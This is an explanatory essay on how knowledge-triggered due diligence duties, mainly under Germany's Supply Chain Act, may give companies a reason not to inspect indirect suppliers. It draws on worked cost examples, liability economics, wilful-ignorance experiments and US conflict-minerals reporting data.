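# Due diligence duties triggered by knowledge, and the incentive not to look

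## How a duty can depend on what a company knows

Supply chain due diligence laws require large companies to keep checking their suppliers for human rights abuses and environmental damage, and to act to prevent and remedy such harm. A supermarket group or carmaker may have thousands of suppliers, and it has never dealt with most of the firms that supply those suppliers. Legislators therefore have to decide how far along the chain a company must look, and when. One solution is a knowledge trigger, a rule under which a duty begins only when the company knows of a possible problem, or is legally treated as knowing of it.

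Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) uses a knowledge trigger for the more distant part of the supply chain. The Act has applied since 2023 to enterprises with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and since 2024 to those with at least 1,000. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) enforces it.

Suppose a German supermarket group buys oranges from a packing house in Spain, which buys them from a farm where seasonal workers pick the fruit. The supermarket has a contract with the packing house, so the packing house is a direct supplier. It has no contract with the farm, so the farm is an indirect supplier. Only the contract matters for this distinction, according to CSR in Deutschland's *FAQ on the Supply Chain Act* (2025), the federal government's explanation of the law. Even if the farm's lorries take the oranges straight to the supermarket's warehouse,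 the farm remains an indirect supplier as long as its contract is with the packing house. However, under section 5(1) of the Act, a supermarket that puts a middleman between itself and the farm to escape its duties must treat the farm as a direct supplier.

### Two levels of duty

Every financial year, the supermarket must analyse the human rights and environmental risks in its own business and at the packing house, and pass the results to the people inside the company who make the relevant decisions. If it finds a risk, it must immediately take preventive measures, including a policy statement on its human rights strategy. It must also remedy violations, check whether its measures work, and document all of this. These duties apply even if nobody has complained and the supermarket has no reason to suspect the packing house of anything.

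The yearly analysis leaves out the farm, but the supermarket has to examine an indirect supplier in two situations. Section 9(3) of the Act applies when the company has "substantiated knowledge", meaning actual indications that a violation at an indirect supplier may be possible. The official interpretation of such indications is fairly broad. Section 5(4) applies when the company must expect a significantly changed or expanded risk in its supply chain, for example, according to CSR in Deutschland, because of new products, projects or fields of business. According to the same source, the resulting analysis also covers indirect suppliers to the extent that the obviously new or changed risks lie with them.

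If the supermarket has sold only German apples and starts to import oranges, its own decision triggers the analysis under section 5(4), and a company always knows about its own new product line. Under section 9(3), by contrast, a supermarket that has sold the same farm's oranges for ten years has no duty to examine the farm until there is some indication of a problem.

The Act gives the farm's workers a way to create that indication. From the day a company falls under the law, it must have a complaints procedure through which people can report risks and violations anywhere in the supply chain, including at indirect suppliers. An orange picker could use it to report unpaid wages, and the supermarket would then find it hard to deny having substantiated knowledge. But pickers on a distant farm may not hear of the procedure, or may not dare to use it. The supermarket can also reach the farm to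 some extent through the packing house, since CSR in Deutschland expects companies to verify that their contractual partners deal appropriately with risks further down the chain.

### From an indication to a plan

Suppose now that a newspaper reports that the farm has been withholding its pickers' wages. Section 9(3) then requires the supermarket to take the following steps, without undue delay and as the occasion warrants:

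1. It carries out a risk analysis that covers the farm.
2. It lays down appropriate preventive measures towards whoever is responsible. These can be controls, help with preventing the risk, or an industry initiative that the supermarket has joined.
3. If a violation is imminent or has already happened, it draws up a plan to prevent, end or minimise the violation, and carries the plan out.
4. It updates its policy statement if the findings call for a change.

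The missing contract matters at the second step, because the supermarket has no agreement with the farm to cancel and no audit clause to enforce. It will usually have to press the packing house to press the farm, or join with other buyers of the same fruit. The government grades the obligations for this reason. CSR in Deutschland describes them as varying with a company's ability to influence its own business, its contractual partners and its other suppliers.

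### The international baseline

The idea of human rights due diligence is older than the German Act. Brunk (2026), in *Zivilrechtliche Fragen zur Umsetzung der EU-Lieferkettenrichtlinie*, traces it to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are recommendations from governments to companies, adopted the same approach that year.

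Under both texts, a company has a duty to look for harm even without a warning. Principle 17 of the UN text extends due diligence to harm that a company causes or contributes to, and to harm directly linked to its operations, products or services through its business relationships, with or without a contract. According to the commentary on the principle, a company with a very large number of businesses in its chain cannot examine each of them, so it should identify the general areas where the risk of harm is most significant, for instance because of a supplier's operating conditions or the product involved, and give those areas priority. The OECD's 2018 guidance on due diligence similarly begins with a broad survey of risks by sector, country, product and company. In this approach, known as risk-based, the severity and likelihood of harm determine where the company looks first.

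A supermarket that followed the baseline would ask where in its range of goods the worst problems are likely to be. It might well identify fruit picked by seasonal migrants, and would then look at orange farms as a group before it had heard anything about a particular one. It might also decide that the packing house, with its permanent staff, deserves little attention. The German Act comes close to reversing these priorities, because the yearly analysis covers the packing house but not the farm. The principle of appropriateness softens this by letting companies address their main risks first, but it does not bring the farm into the yearly analysis.

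Under the UN text, a company's leverage over a supplier affects only what the company should do about a problem. Under the German Act, the lack of a contract also affects whether the company has to look for the problem at all. There is a practical case for the German solution, because an analysis costs money, a company can check a list of its contractual partners fairly easily, and BAFA can check whether it did so. But a company does not need influence over a farm to find out that farms of that kind often mistreat their workers.

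Germany first tried to put the baseline into practice without a statute. In its National Action Plan of December 2016, which was based on the UN principles, the government said it expected all enterprises based in Germany to respect human rights throughout their supply and value chains. A representative government survey in 2020 found that fewer than one fifth of enterprises with more than 500 employees met that expectation. The government concluded that voluntary commitments were not enough, and the LkSG followed in July 2021.

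Some of the Act's supporters reject the idea that it abandoned the baseline. Initiative Lieferkettengesetz (2025), an alliance of German civil society groups that campaigns for supply chain legislation, published a short legal opinion that describes the LkSG as taking a risk-based approach to the whole chain, and recommends keeping that approach and explaining it better. The official FAQ gives this view some support, since the government answers "Yes" to the question whether the Act covers the entire supply chain. But the same answer makes action at indirect suppliers conditional on actual indications. The farm is therefore within the Act's scope from the start, but the supermarket has no duty to examine it until there are such indications. The practical difference between the two readings depends on how much information is needed to count as an indication. If general reports about labour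 conditions on Spanish fruit farms suffice, a supermarket that pays attention will have to examine the farm almost as early as it would under the UN principles.

### What starts a duty, what it demands, and what a breach costs

The trigger of a duty, its content and the penalty for breaching it are easy to confuse, but a law can be strict on one and lenient on another.

The start of a financial year triggers the duty for the packing house, and an indication or a changed risk triggers it for the farm.

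The same standard, appropriateness, applies to the duty at both levels. The Act sets four criteria for it: the type and scope of the company's business, its ability to influence the risk, the severity of the violation, and its own part in causing the risk. CSR in Deutschland adds that BAFA must judge a decision as of the time the company made it, without hindsight. Lawyers call this an obligation of means, because the company must make appropriate efforts but need not guarantee a result. A supermarket that responded sensibly to the newspaper report has complied even if the farm goes on withholding wages. This standard, which critics of the Act may find too lenient, does not depend on the knowledge trigger. A legislator could require modest efforts along the entire chain from the first day, roughly as the UN principles recommend, or could require a guaranteed result from companies that have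 received a warning.

BAFA can impose fines, but a breach of the Act gives the orange picker no claim for damages. Section 3(3) rules out civil liability for such breaches and leaves any liability under other laws in place. A legislator can change the consequences of a breach separately from the duty, as the EU recently showed. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, or CSDDD, originally obliged member states to let victims claim damages for breaches of its human rights duties. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, explains that the 2026 revision deleted this obligation, in Article 29(1), and argues that member states should introduce civil liability anyway. The deletion did not release any company from a duty to investigate, though it may well affect how much effort companies put into it.

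What a company knows can matter in three ways. It can start the duty, as in section 9(3). It affects what efforts are appropriate, since BAFA looks at the situation at the time of the decision. It also affects whether the company can be fined, because the Act penalises only intentional or negligent breaches. Knowledge would still matter in the last two ways under a law without a knowledge trigger. With the trigger, it also determines whether the company has to look in the first place.

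### The German law in late 2026

The LkSG is still in force, but the governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats intends to replace it. As a first step, the cabinet approved a bill in September 2025, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2025), which reached the Bundestag in October. The bill would abolish the annual public report on due diligence, retroactively from January 2023, but keep the due diligence duties. The government estimates that the roughly 5,200 companies that had to report would save a total of about 4.1 million euros a year, which is about 800 euros per company.

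The change to the fines matters more for indirect suppliers. Under the bill, BAFA could fine a company only for failing to take preventive or remedial measures, for failing to draw up or carry out a plan against a violation, or for having no complaints procedure. Except for the complaints procedure, the failure would have to concern a human rights risk, so BAFA could not fine purely environmental failures. A supermarket that ignored the newspaper report would still be in breach of section 9(3), but BAFA could fine it only for the third step, the missing plan, and not for the missing risk analysis. Even then, the highest fines, which rise with a company's turnover, would not apply, because the bill reserves them for failures in the company's own business and at its direct suppliers.

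The bill has not become law. The German chambers of commerce expected the Bundestag to pass it at the beginning of 2026 (DIHK, *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*). The Bundestag debated it on 16 January (Taylor Wessing, *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change*, 2026) but had not voted by 19 August (ZDFheute, *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*), and no report of a vote had appeared by early December. The economics ministry had already instructed BAFA in September 2025 to pursue only "serious" violations.

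In July 2026 the coalition decided on a larger change, to transpose the EU directive into German law one to one. Van Rinsum (2026) reports in *Reformpaket der Koalition* that the rules would then cover only 150 companies, those with at least 5,000 employees and a worldwide net turnover above 1.5 billion euros. These thresholds come from the Omnibus I Directive, which narrowed the CSDDD in 2026. A faithful transposition would also change what triggers the duty for the companies still covered, because the EU text requires a first, rough survey of the chain without waiting for a warning.

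It is disputed whether Germany may cut the law back so far. In *Umsetzung der Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive nach der Omnibus-I-Richtlinie*, a legal opinion for the Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, Grabosch (2026) argues that international and European law limit any weakening of the LkSG because they ban regression, meaning the use of new legislation to lower existing protection. By contrast, the National Regulatory Control Council, which reviews the costs of federal bills, objected in its comments on the 2025 bill that German rules stricter than the EU's put German business at a disadvantage, and called for their immediate removal.

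The coalition announced that it would act "in autumn 2026", before the EU's deadline of 26 July 2028 (Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, *Die Umsetzung des EU-Lieferkettengesetzes*, 2026). On 10 November, the environmental group Robin Wood was still asking supporters to write to the justice minister, whose ministry was working on company liability (Otten, *JETZT*, 2026). Until a new act takes effect, companies with 1,000 or more employees in Germany must follow the LkSG, including its rule on substantiated knowledge.

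## The argument that a knowledge trigger rewards not looking

If the supermarket sends an inspector to the orange farm and he finds that the farmer is withholding wages, the supermarket acquires the duties that section 9(3) of the LkSG attaches to substantiated knowledge. A competitor that buys from the same farm and sends nobody has none of these duties until somebody warns it. Critics of knowledge triggers infer that the rule rewards the competitor. Their argument has four premises:

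1. Knowledge of a possible violation creates duties that cost money.
2. The company largely controls whether it obtains that knowledge.
3. Ignorance carries no comparable cost.
4. The company chooses whatever costs it least.

If all four hold, the company will not look, even if nobody at the supermarket wishes the pickers harm. A manager with a fixed budget may notice that inspecting distant farms creates new expenses, while inspecting the packing house fulfils a duty the company already has.

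### A worked example

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the farm is abusing its workers (p = 0.1), and an inspection costs €20,000 (s). If the supermarket learns of an abuse, however it learns of it, it has to spend €1,000,000 on legally required measures (R). If it does not inspect, there is still a one in five chance that a newspaper or a complaint will alert it to an existing abuse (q = 0.2).

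A supermarket that inspects a farm always pays for the inspection, and pays for the measures one time in ten. Its expected cost, the average over many such farms, is s + pR, or €120,000. A supermarket that does not inspect pays for the measures only if there is an abuse and a warning arrives, so its expected cost is pqR, or €20,000. Not inspecting therefore saves it an average of €100,000 per farm.

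Suppose an abuse costs the workers €5 million if nobody deals with it. Without an inspection, there is an 8 per cent chance that an abuse exists and stays hidden, so the expected harm to the workers is €400,000. An inspection would prevent all of this harm, but the supermarket would have to pay an extra €100,000 for a benefit that goes to the workers.

The inspection accounts for only €20,000 of that bill. The other €80,000 is the expected cost of dealing with abuses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so a government that paid for every inspection would leave four fifths of the incentive in place. More frequent warnings would not remove the incentive either. The difference between the two costs is s + p(1 − q)R, and even if a warning were certain (q = 1), the supermarket would save s, the price of the inspection, by waiting for it.

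Inspections are not always worthwhile for society either. With these figures, the harm from a hidden abuse must exceed €1.25 million for an inspection to prevent more harm than it costs. Many human rights lawyers would reject weighing wages and injuries against a company's expenses in monetary terms.

The example also assumes that an inspector finds every abuse, that any warning counts as substantiated knowledge, and that the measures end the abuse completely and cost the same whenever they begin. It leaves out fines, scandals and any commercial use of the inspector's findings. Real inspections miss some abuses. If the inspector missed half of them, looking would cost the supermarket €60,000 more than not looking and would prevent only €200,000 of harm.

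The supermarket saves the million by not looking only if it would obey the law once it knew of an abuse. A company that intended to ignore its duties would never have spent the money. The incentive not to look is therefore strongest for companies that would act on what they found.

### Warnings that arrive unasked

The second premise is only partly true. Newspapers, trade unions and aid organisations publish what they find whether or not the supermarket wants to read it, and pickers may use the complaints procedure. The supermarket's own staff may also notice problems, as when a buyer visits the farm to check the fruit and sees where the pickers sleep. If such warnings reached the supermarket nine times out of ten, not looking would cost it €90,000, and it would save only €30,000 by waiting. If general reports about Spanish fruit farms counted as indications, q would be close to 1.

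But a warning is least likely on farms with no local press, no union and no inspector from the labour ministry, and those are the farms where the supermarket saves the most by not looking. The supermarket can also lower the chance of a warning. If it does little to tell pickers about its complaints procedure, and the chance falls from 20 to 5 per cent, the expected cost of ignorance falls from €20,000 to €5,000.

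Contracts can have a similar effect. Schönfelder (2025), in *Lessons learned from Germany with impressions from Norway*, describes codes of conduct that require direct suppliers to guarantee that no violations occur, under threat of immediate termination. He argues that such clauses encourage suppliers to hide problems, and a packing house that hides what it knows about the farm also withholds a warning. He cites a February 2025 paper in which European Commission staff conceded that companies relying on such information may be guided more by media reports and complaints than by a structured risk analysis.

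### What knowledge is worth to the company

Knowledge about a farm can be useful for business, contrary to the third premise. A supermarket that knows its growers is less likely to lose a delivery to a strike or to face press reports about abuse on the farms that grow its oranges. Suppose that a warning from outside always brings a scandal, which adds to the cost of the measures, and that the supermarket avoids this extra cost if it finds the abuse itself. The extra cost would have to reach €5 million for looking to cost as little as not looking. A well-known supermarket might well fear a loss of that size, but a company that makes valves for other manufacturers probably would not, because few consumers have heard of it.

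A company can also collect commercially useful information without collecting the kind that triggers a duty. The buyer who visits the farm can measure the sugar content of the oranges and never ask about wages.

The first premise depends on how much a company has to do once it knows. A supermarket with little influence over the farm may satisfy the LkSG by joining an industry initiative. If the measures cost €100,000 instead of €1 million, the supermarket would save €28,000 by not looking, most of which is the cost of the inspection. But the cheaper measures would probably also help the workers less.

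On the fourth premise, companies do not act only to minimise costs. Some inspect distant suppliers out of conviction, or because their investors and customers expect it, and Schönfelder notes that the Commission itself pointed out how many companies already look beyond their direct suppliers. The argument therefore predicts that companies will face pressure not to look, but how many give in to it is an empirical question. Legislators can also discourage ignorance by fining companies for failing to find out what they should have known, or by requiring them to survey the whole chain first.

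### A penalty for companies that look

Schönfelder, a lawyer who advises and trains companies on due diligence, reports that many companies covered by the LkSG concentrate on their direct suppliers and try to avoid obtaining substantiated knowledge. He says they send the same questionnaire to large numbers of direct suppliers, regardless of what the suppliers sell. In the coffee trade, he points out, child labour and low wages are problems on the farms, not in a trader's office in Hamburg. He gives no figures for how common the avoidance is, and his publisher, the Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, campaigns for stricter laws.

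He directed his main argument at the EU. In February 2025 the Commission proposed to limit the regular duties under the CSDDD to a company's own business and its direct suppliers, and to extend them to indirect suppliers only where the company had "plausible information" about a problem. Schönfelder objected that this would penalise the companies that had gone furthest. A company that analyses its whole chain, as the UN and OECD texts recommend, is the most likely to come across plausible information, and each discovery would bring it new obligations. A company that had never looked would have no such obligations. (The Omnibus I Directive, as adopted in 2026, requires a first, rough survey of the chain.)

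In the worked example, a supermarket that inspects fifty such farms expects to pay €5 million more than a competitor that inspects none. It has to recover that money from its customers or its shareholders, while the competitor can sell the same oranges for less. A company that began inspecting voluntarily may therefore find it hard to continue once a law attaches duties to what it finds.

In a footnote, Schönfelder qualifies his argument. The CSDDD lets companies deal with the most severe and likely harms first, so a company that finds serious problems on distant farms could use them to justify giving some risks at its direct suppliers a lower priority. The savings might make looking the cheaper choice. If an abuse at the farm allowed the supermarket to save €500,000 elsewhere, the net cost of acting on it would halve, and the supermarket would gain only €60,000 by not looking, rather than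 €100,000. For this effect alone to make looking cheaper, the saving would have to exceed €1.25 million, which is more than the measures themselves cost.

Schönfelder expects that many companies' first impulse will still be to avoid the information. That seems plausible, because the new duties are certain, while the saving depends on whether an authority accepts the company's priorities. Companies have even less room for savings under the German Act, because they can adjust what they do about risks at their direct suppliers but must still analyse those risks every year.

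### Economic models of liability and information

Economists studied this problem long before any supply chain law existed. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked when the threat of liability leads people to find out how dangerous their activities are. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, summarise his results and build on them. In models of this type, an activity may cause either large or small damage, and the person responsible does not know which. Information is useful because it lets that person take great care when the potential damage is large and less when it is small. In Shavell's analysis, people care only about average costs and have no insurance.

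Shavell found that people obtain the amount of information that is best for society under strict liability, where they pay for all the harm they cause however careful they were. They bear the full cost of acting in ignorance, so information is worth as much to them as to society. In the orange farm example, if the supermarket had to pay the workers €5 million for every abuse it left alone, whether or not it knew about it, not looking would cost it €420,000 on average and looking would cost it €120,000, so it would send the inspector.

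Under a negligence rule, people pay only if they took too little care, and the result depends on how courts judge this. Shavell compared rules that consider only the level of care with rules that also consider the decision to become informed, and concluded that only some lead to the best outcome. In another 1992 analysis, Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence can even give people too strong a reason to seek information, because anyone who meets the standard of care escapes liability. Neither result applies directly to the LkSG, whose rule for indirect suppliers is closest to a negligence rule under which a court considers whether a company took proper care given what it knew, but not why it knew so little.

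Bajtelsmit and Thistle then added insurance and assumed that people dislike risk. They found that people may prefer ignorance even if information is free. Someone who does not know whether an activity is dangerous can buy insurance at an average price. Finding out leads to either a low premium or a high one, and this risk may outweigh the benefit of choosing the right level of care. The parallel with supply chains is loose because the supermarket fears a duty to act, which an insurer would not normally take over.

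A law that obliges people to share what they know can also discourage them from learning it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, a working paper that preceded their 1985 article, examined a seller who can test a product before selling it. Suppose that the product is equally likely to be worth €100 or €40 to buyers. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers who hear nothing suspect a bad result and offer €40. The seller therefore tests, and publishes the result if it is good. If the law instead requires every seller who has tested to publish the result, and sellers obey, buyers know that a silent seller has not tested, so they offer the average, €70. A seller who tests will receive €100 or €40, which is also €70 on average, less the cost of the test. So the seller does not test, and buyers learn less than they would if disclosure were voluntary.

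The result holds only if buyers draw the right conclusion from silence and sellers cannot prove that they are ignorant. Real markets often don't meet these conditions, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice* (Dranove, 2024) discusses why many sellers do not disclose voluntarily as the theory predicts. The German rule, like the disclosure law in the example, imposes a duty on whoever has the information but no duty to obtain it. But a seller without a disclosure duty has a reason to test when buyers punish silence, and shoppers rarely punish a supermarket for saying nothing about a farm they have never heard of.

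### When monitoring raises a company's own liability

Under the American rule of strict vicarious liability, a company is liable for crimes its employees commit, even if it forbade them. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen (1994) showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that this rule can also discourage companies from monitoring their staff. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) explain in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that monitoring affects a company's expected penalty in two ways. It deters some employees, which lowers the penalty, but it also makes the authorities more likely to discover the remaining crimes, which raises it.

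In their example, five employees of an unmonitored company commit a crime, and the authorities discover each crime with a probability of one in five. The company therefore expects to pay one fine, F. If it monitors its staff, only three employees commit the crime, but the probability of discovery rises to one in two. The company now expects to pay 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive, because the extra 0.5F grows with F.

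This seems to contradict Shavell, who found that strict liability gives people the right incentive to learn, but injurers in his model pay for harm whether or not they know about it. In Arlen's model, a crime may remain undiscovered, and the company's own monitoring helps to reveal it. Arlen and Kraakman mention several ways this can happen: prosecutors can demand company records, employees may receive rewards for reporting crimes, and managers may be personally liable if they stay silent. In one case, the US government used a trading firm's own records and taped telephone calls against it.

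Supply chain rules with a knowledge trigger are closer to Arlen's case, because a hidden abuse costs the company nothing. Inspections may deter abuse there too, since a farmer who expects inspectors may pay wages on time. But the deterrent effect would have to be very strong to remove the incentive not to look. In the orange example, if inspections deterred every abuse, looking would cost the supermarket €20,000, the same as not looking.

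Arlen and Kraakman propose attaching the duty to monitoring itself. If a company that monitors properly escapes the fine, discovery no longer adds to its penalty. In their example, the fine is twice the cost of monitoring. A company that does not monitor expects to pay one fine, so monitoring costs it half as much and it will monitor. This works only if courts can tell what proper monitoring is, although they think that even a badly defined duty will produce some monitoring where strict liability may produce none. They also assume that the company maximises its profits.

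Arlen and Kraakman do not recommend a full exemption for companies that fulfil the duty. A company that paid nothing for its employees' crimes would do too little to prevent them, and would produce too much because the price of its goods would leave out the harm. They therefore favour high penalties that fall sharply for companies that monitor, investigate and report, but that leave some liability in every case. In a 2013 interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen also opposed a defence for companies with compliance programmes because such programmes are "all too easy to fake". She admitted that evidence of deterrence is very difficult to find, since statistics count only detected crimes.

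Hamdani and Klement extended the point to penalties that threaten a firm's survival, such as the conviction that ruined the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. They showed that such penalties may discourage professional firms from monitoring for misconduct, and identified conditions under which civil fines might deter it better.

The yearly analysis of the packing house is a duty to monitor of the kind that Arlen and Kraakman describe. The supermarket has no such duty to look at the farm, but it acquires a duty if it looks and finds something.

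### The lawyers' fear of due diligence

Company lawyers had raised a similar objection before the UN principles existed. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who drafted them as the UN's special representative, noted in a 2009 report that some corporate counsel feared human rights due diligence would increase their companies' liability. An investigation produces documents that a plaintiff can use to show the company knew. Sherman and Lehr (2010), in *Human Rights Due Diligence*, replied that not investigating is the greater risk. Sherman, a member of Ruggie's team, had been an in-house lawyer for thirty years.

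Their reply deals mainly with lawsuits under the Alien Tort Statute, an eighteenth-century American law that foreign victims of serious abuses had begun to use against companies. Plaintiffs often accused a company of helping a government commit such abuses, and had to prove substantial assistance and, depending on the court, either intent or knowledge. Sherman and Lehr argue that plaintiffs can prove the assistance whether or not the company has investigated. If the test is intent, due diligence helps the defence. When victims sued the oil company Talisman over crimes by the government of Sudan, the court noted that Talisman had urged the government to improve its conduct and stop using the company's airstrips.

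They argue that ignorance seldom protects a company under a knowledge test. Crimes against large numbers of people are usually public already. Courts may also find constructive knowledge, which means treating a company as knowing what a reasonable person would have concluded from the facts it had. In a case about the South African apartheid regime, a court held that the knowledge of employees below management level could count as the company's.

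Other claims do not require knowledge. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the company should have known of the danger. A court allowed such a claim against Exxon Mobil to go to a jury. Indonesian security forces hired by the company had allegedly killed and tortured people. Shareholders can also sue directors for mismanagement, and a company that has looked for risks is better able to defend itself.

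Sherman and Lehr concede that knowledge can create difficulties. For example, a retailer that advertises goods made without child labour has to correct its advertising if it finds a child at work in a supplier's factory. Nike paid $1.5 million to settle a lawsuit accusing it of exaggerating its success against labour abuses. Sherman and Lehr answer that these difficulties are a reason to find out early and to make only accurate statements. Companies can also keep consultations with their lawyers confidential, although the facts remain open to discovery. Sherman (2012) said in a speech that the UN principles do not require a company to publish its entire risk assessment.

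Some commentators wanted to go further and give any company that carries out due diligence in good faith a defence to lawsuits under the statute. Sherman and Lehr reject this because victims of killings or torture need compensation even if the company followed a sound procedure. If there is to be such a defence, they would limit it to punitive damages and to the conduct of junior employees who broke company rules.

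Sherman and Lehr's argument is strong where ignorance is no defence, but a knowledge trigger makes ignorance a defence. Under the LkSG, the supermarket faces neither damages nor a fine for failing to examine a farm if it had no indication of a violation there. American law has also become less threatening since the Supreme Court restricted the reach of the Alien Tort Statute in *Kiobel* in 2013. Sherman and Lehr had notorious abuses in mind, which a company would hear about anyway. Their claim that due diligence will rarely reveal anything new amounts to setting q near 1. If the abuse is unpaid wages on a single farm and no newspaper has reported it, a cautious lawyer could accept nearly everything they write and still advise the supermarket not to send the inspector.

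## Evidence that people and companies avoid knowledge

A company that follows the cautious lawyer's advice not to look leaves little evidence, because there is no inspection and no report. Researchers therefore have to study the behaviour indirectly. Economists have watched people decline information in laboratory experiments. There are also statistics and testimony about other laws that attach duties or penalties to knowledge, and a few people who work with German companies have described what they see.

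### Free information that people decline

The standard experiment comes from Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. One participant, called the dictator, chooses between two options that determine how much money the dictator and an anonymous second person receive. In the baseline version, the dictator knows all the amounts. Option A pays the dictator $6 and the other person $1, while option B pays each $5. According to Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, 74 per cent of dictators chose B, giving up $1 so that the other person would get $4 more.

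In the version with hidden information, A still pays the dictator $6 and B still pays $5, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the other person's amounts are swapped, which would make A better for both. The dictator can find out for free by clicking a button. Anyone who cares about the other person has a reason to click, yet 44 per cent of dictators did not, and 86 per cent of those who stayed ignorant took A. When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37 per cent of all dictators chose the fair option, half the share in the baseline.

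In terms of the orange farm example, the inspection is free and no warning arrives. A dictator who looks has a 50% chance of having to choose between a dollar and a clear conscience, and that was enough to make many people avoid the information.

The button may have distorted the result, because clicking takes effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders. Dictators had to open one of them, so looking and not looking took the same effort, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Of these dictators, 53 per cent opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and all of them took A. When interests conflicted, the share of fair choices fell from 78 per cent in the baseline to 22 per cent with the folders.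 Only 27 of the 54 students were dictators, so the percentages depend on very few people. Most of the dictators who looked and found a conflict also took A, which suggests that some people act selfishly even when they know the consequences.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments with 6,531 participants in total. About 40 per cent avoided information that they could easily have obtained. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common among people who could avoid the information than among those who received it automatically. Vu gives the rates as 39 and 55 per cent.

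Ignorance explains only part of the gap in behaviour. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, in Scientific American, reports that people who had asked for the information were seven percentage points more likely to choose the altruistic option than people who had received it without asking. Generous people seem more inclined to look, so those who do not look probably include many who would have been selfish anyway. The researchers could not rule out that some participants just failed to click to see the information.

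The share of people who stay ignorant also varies widely. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews 14 published studies that used this game, in which the share ranged from 16 to 73 per cent, with a median of 44. People avoided information less often when it was cheap or when fairness cost them little, as the economic argument predicts. But the review also lists studies that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a database of economic experiments, describes a similar game by Lind and colleagues in which 78 per cent of dictators looked, and selfish choices were not significantly more common than in the baseline.

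In the experiments in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014), the default strongly affected how many dictators stayed ignorant. The share was 45 per cent when they had to click to become informed, 25 per cent when they had to click either way, and 3 per cent when they had to click to remain ignorant. The LkSG sets different defaults for the two suppliers in the orange example. The supermarket has to analyse the packing house every year, but it remains ignorant about the farm unless somebody acts.

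However, the dictator game is a poor model of a supermarket group. The sums are small, no law applies, and participants gain only a better opinion of themselves by staying ignorant. A company has lawyers who know exactly which facts trigger a duty, but it may also employ people whose job is to look for problems. The experiments make it credible that decent people, including managers, will avoid unwelcome facts, but they cannot show how often a company with thousands of employees does so.

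### "Reason to believe" in American mineral reporting

The American rule on conflict minerals has a knowledge trigger, and there are good statistics on it. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have partly financed themselves by trading tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the stock market, to make companies report on their use of these minerals. Under the SEC's 2012 rule, a company that needs them for its products must first make a reasonable, good-faith inquiry into their country of origin. If the inquiry gives it reason to believe that the minerals may have come from the Congo or a neighbouring country, and may not be scrap, it must carry out due diligence on their source and file a longer report.

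The rule therefore requires a limited search before the knowledge trigger applies. A company that wanted to avoid the larger duty could still ask its suppliers vague questions, receive vague answers, and conclude that it had no reason to believe the larger duty applied.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how companies responded in *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last report that the Dodd-Frank Act required of it. It randomly sampled 100 of the 1,017 filings from 2023, giving its estimates a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. After inquiring into the origin of their minerals, 47 per cent of companies said the minerals might have come from the region, and 33 per cent said they could not tell. Yet 94 per cent of all filing companies carried out due diligence, twice the share that had reported a possible link to the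 region, which suggests that companies were not widely using ignorance to escape it.

They did so although the SEC's staff had announced in 2017 that it would not recommend enforcing this part of the rule. That relief was still in place in May 2026, according to *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden. Some companies told their customers more than the rule requires, and one industry representative told GAO that companies keep reporting because of market pressure and fear of losing business.

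But an estimated 62 per cent of the companies that carried out due diligence still could not say whether their minerals came from the region. The figure for the previous year was 53 per cent, according to GAO's earlier *Conflict Minerals* report, though the difference may be due to sampling.

GAO found many reasons for this that have nothing to do with avoidance, so a company can make an honest effort and still learn almost nothing. A manufacturer may be many stages away from the smelter that processed its tin. Two thirds of companies reported difficulty with complex supply chains or missing product information, and 43 per cent reported incomplete or inaccurate answers from suppliers. Smelters and refiners treat the countries they buy from as a trade secret, so the organisations that audit them may publish only a combined list or a risk category.

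The rule gives companies little reason to try harder to trace their minerals. Since 2014, a company has needed an independent audit only if it describes its products as "DRC conflict free". None of the companies in the sample did so, and only seven of the 1,017 filed an audit. A company that reports an unknown origin avoids that expense. Of the companies that carried out due diligence, 15 per cent could say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of them said no. Perhaps only companies with clean sources can trace their minerals that far, or companies drop a bad source as soon as they find one, or some prefer an uncertain report to a damaging one. The filings do not show which explanation is right.

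They also leave out companies that stopped filing. The number of filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. Mergers explain part of the decline, but industry representatives told GAO that some companies think the SEC is unlikely to punish them for not filing. Companies that do not want to know are probably more common among those that stopped filing than among the 1,017 that filed.

There may soon be no new evidence. In June 2026 the two Republicans who lead the House Financial Services Committee asked the president to let the SEC lift or overhaul the rule, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access* (2026).

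### Online services that search although they need not

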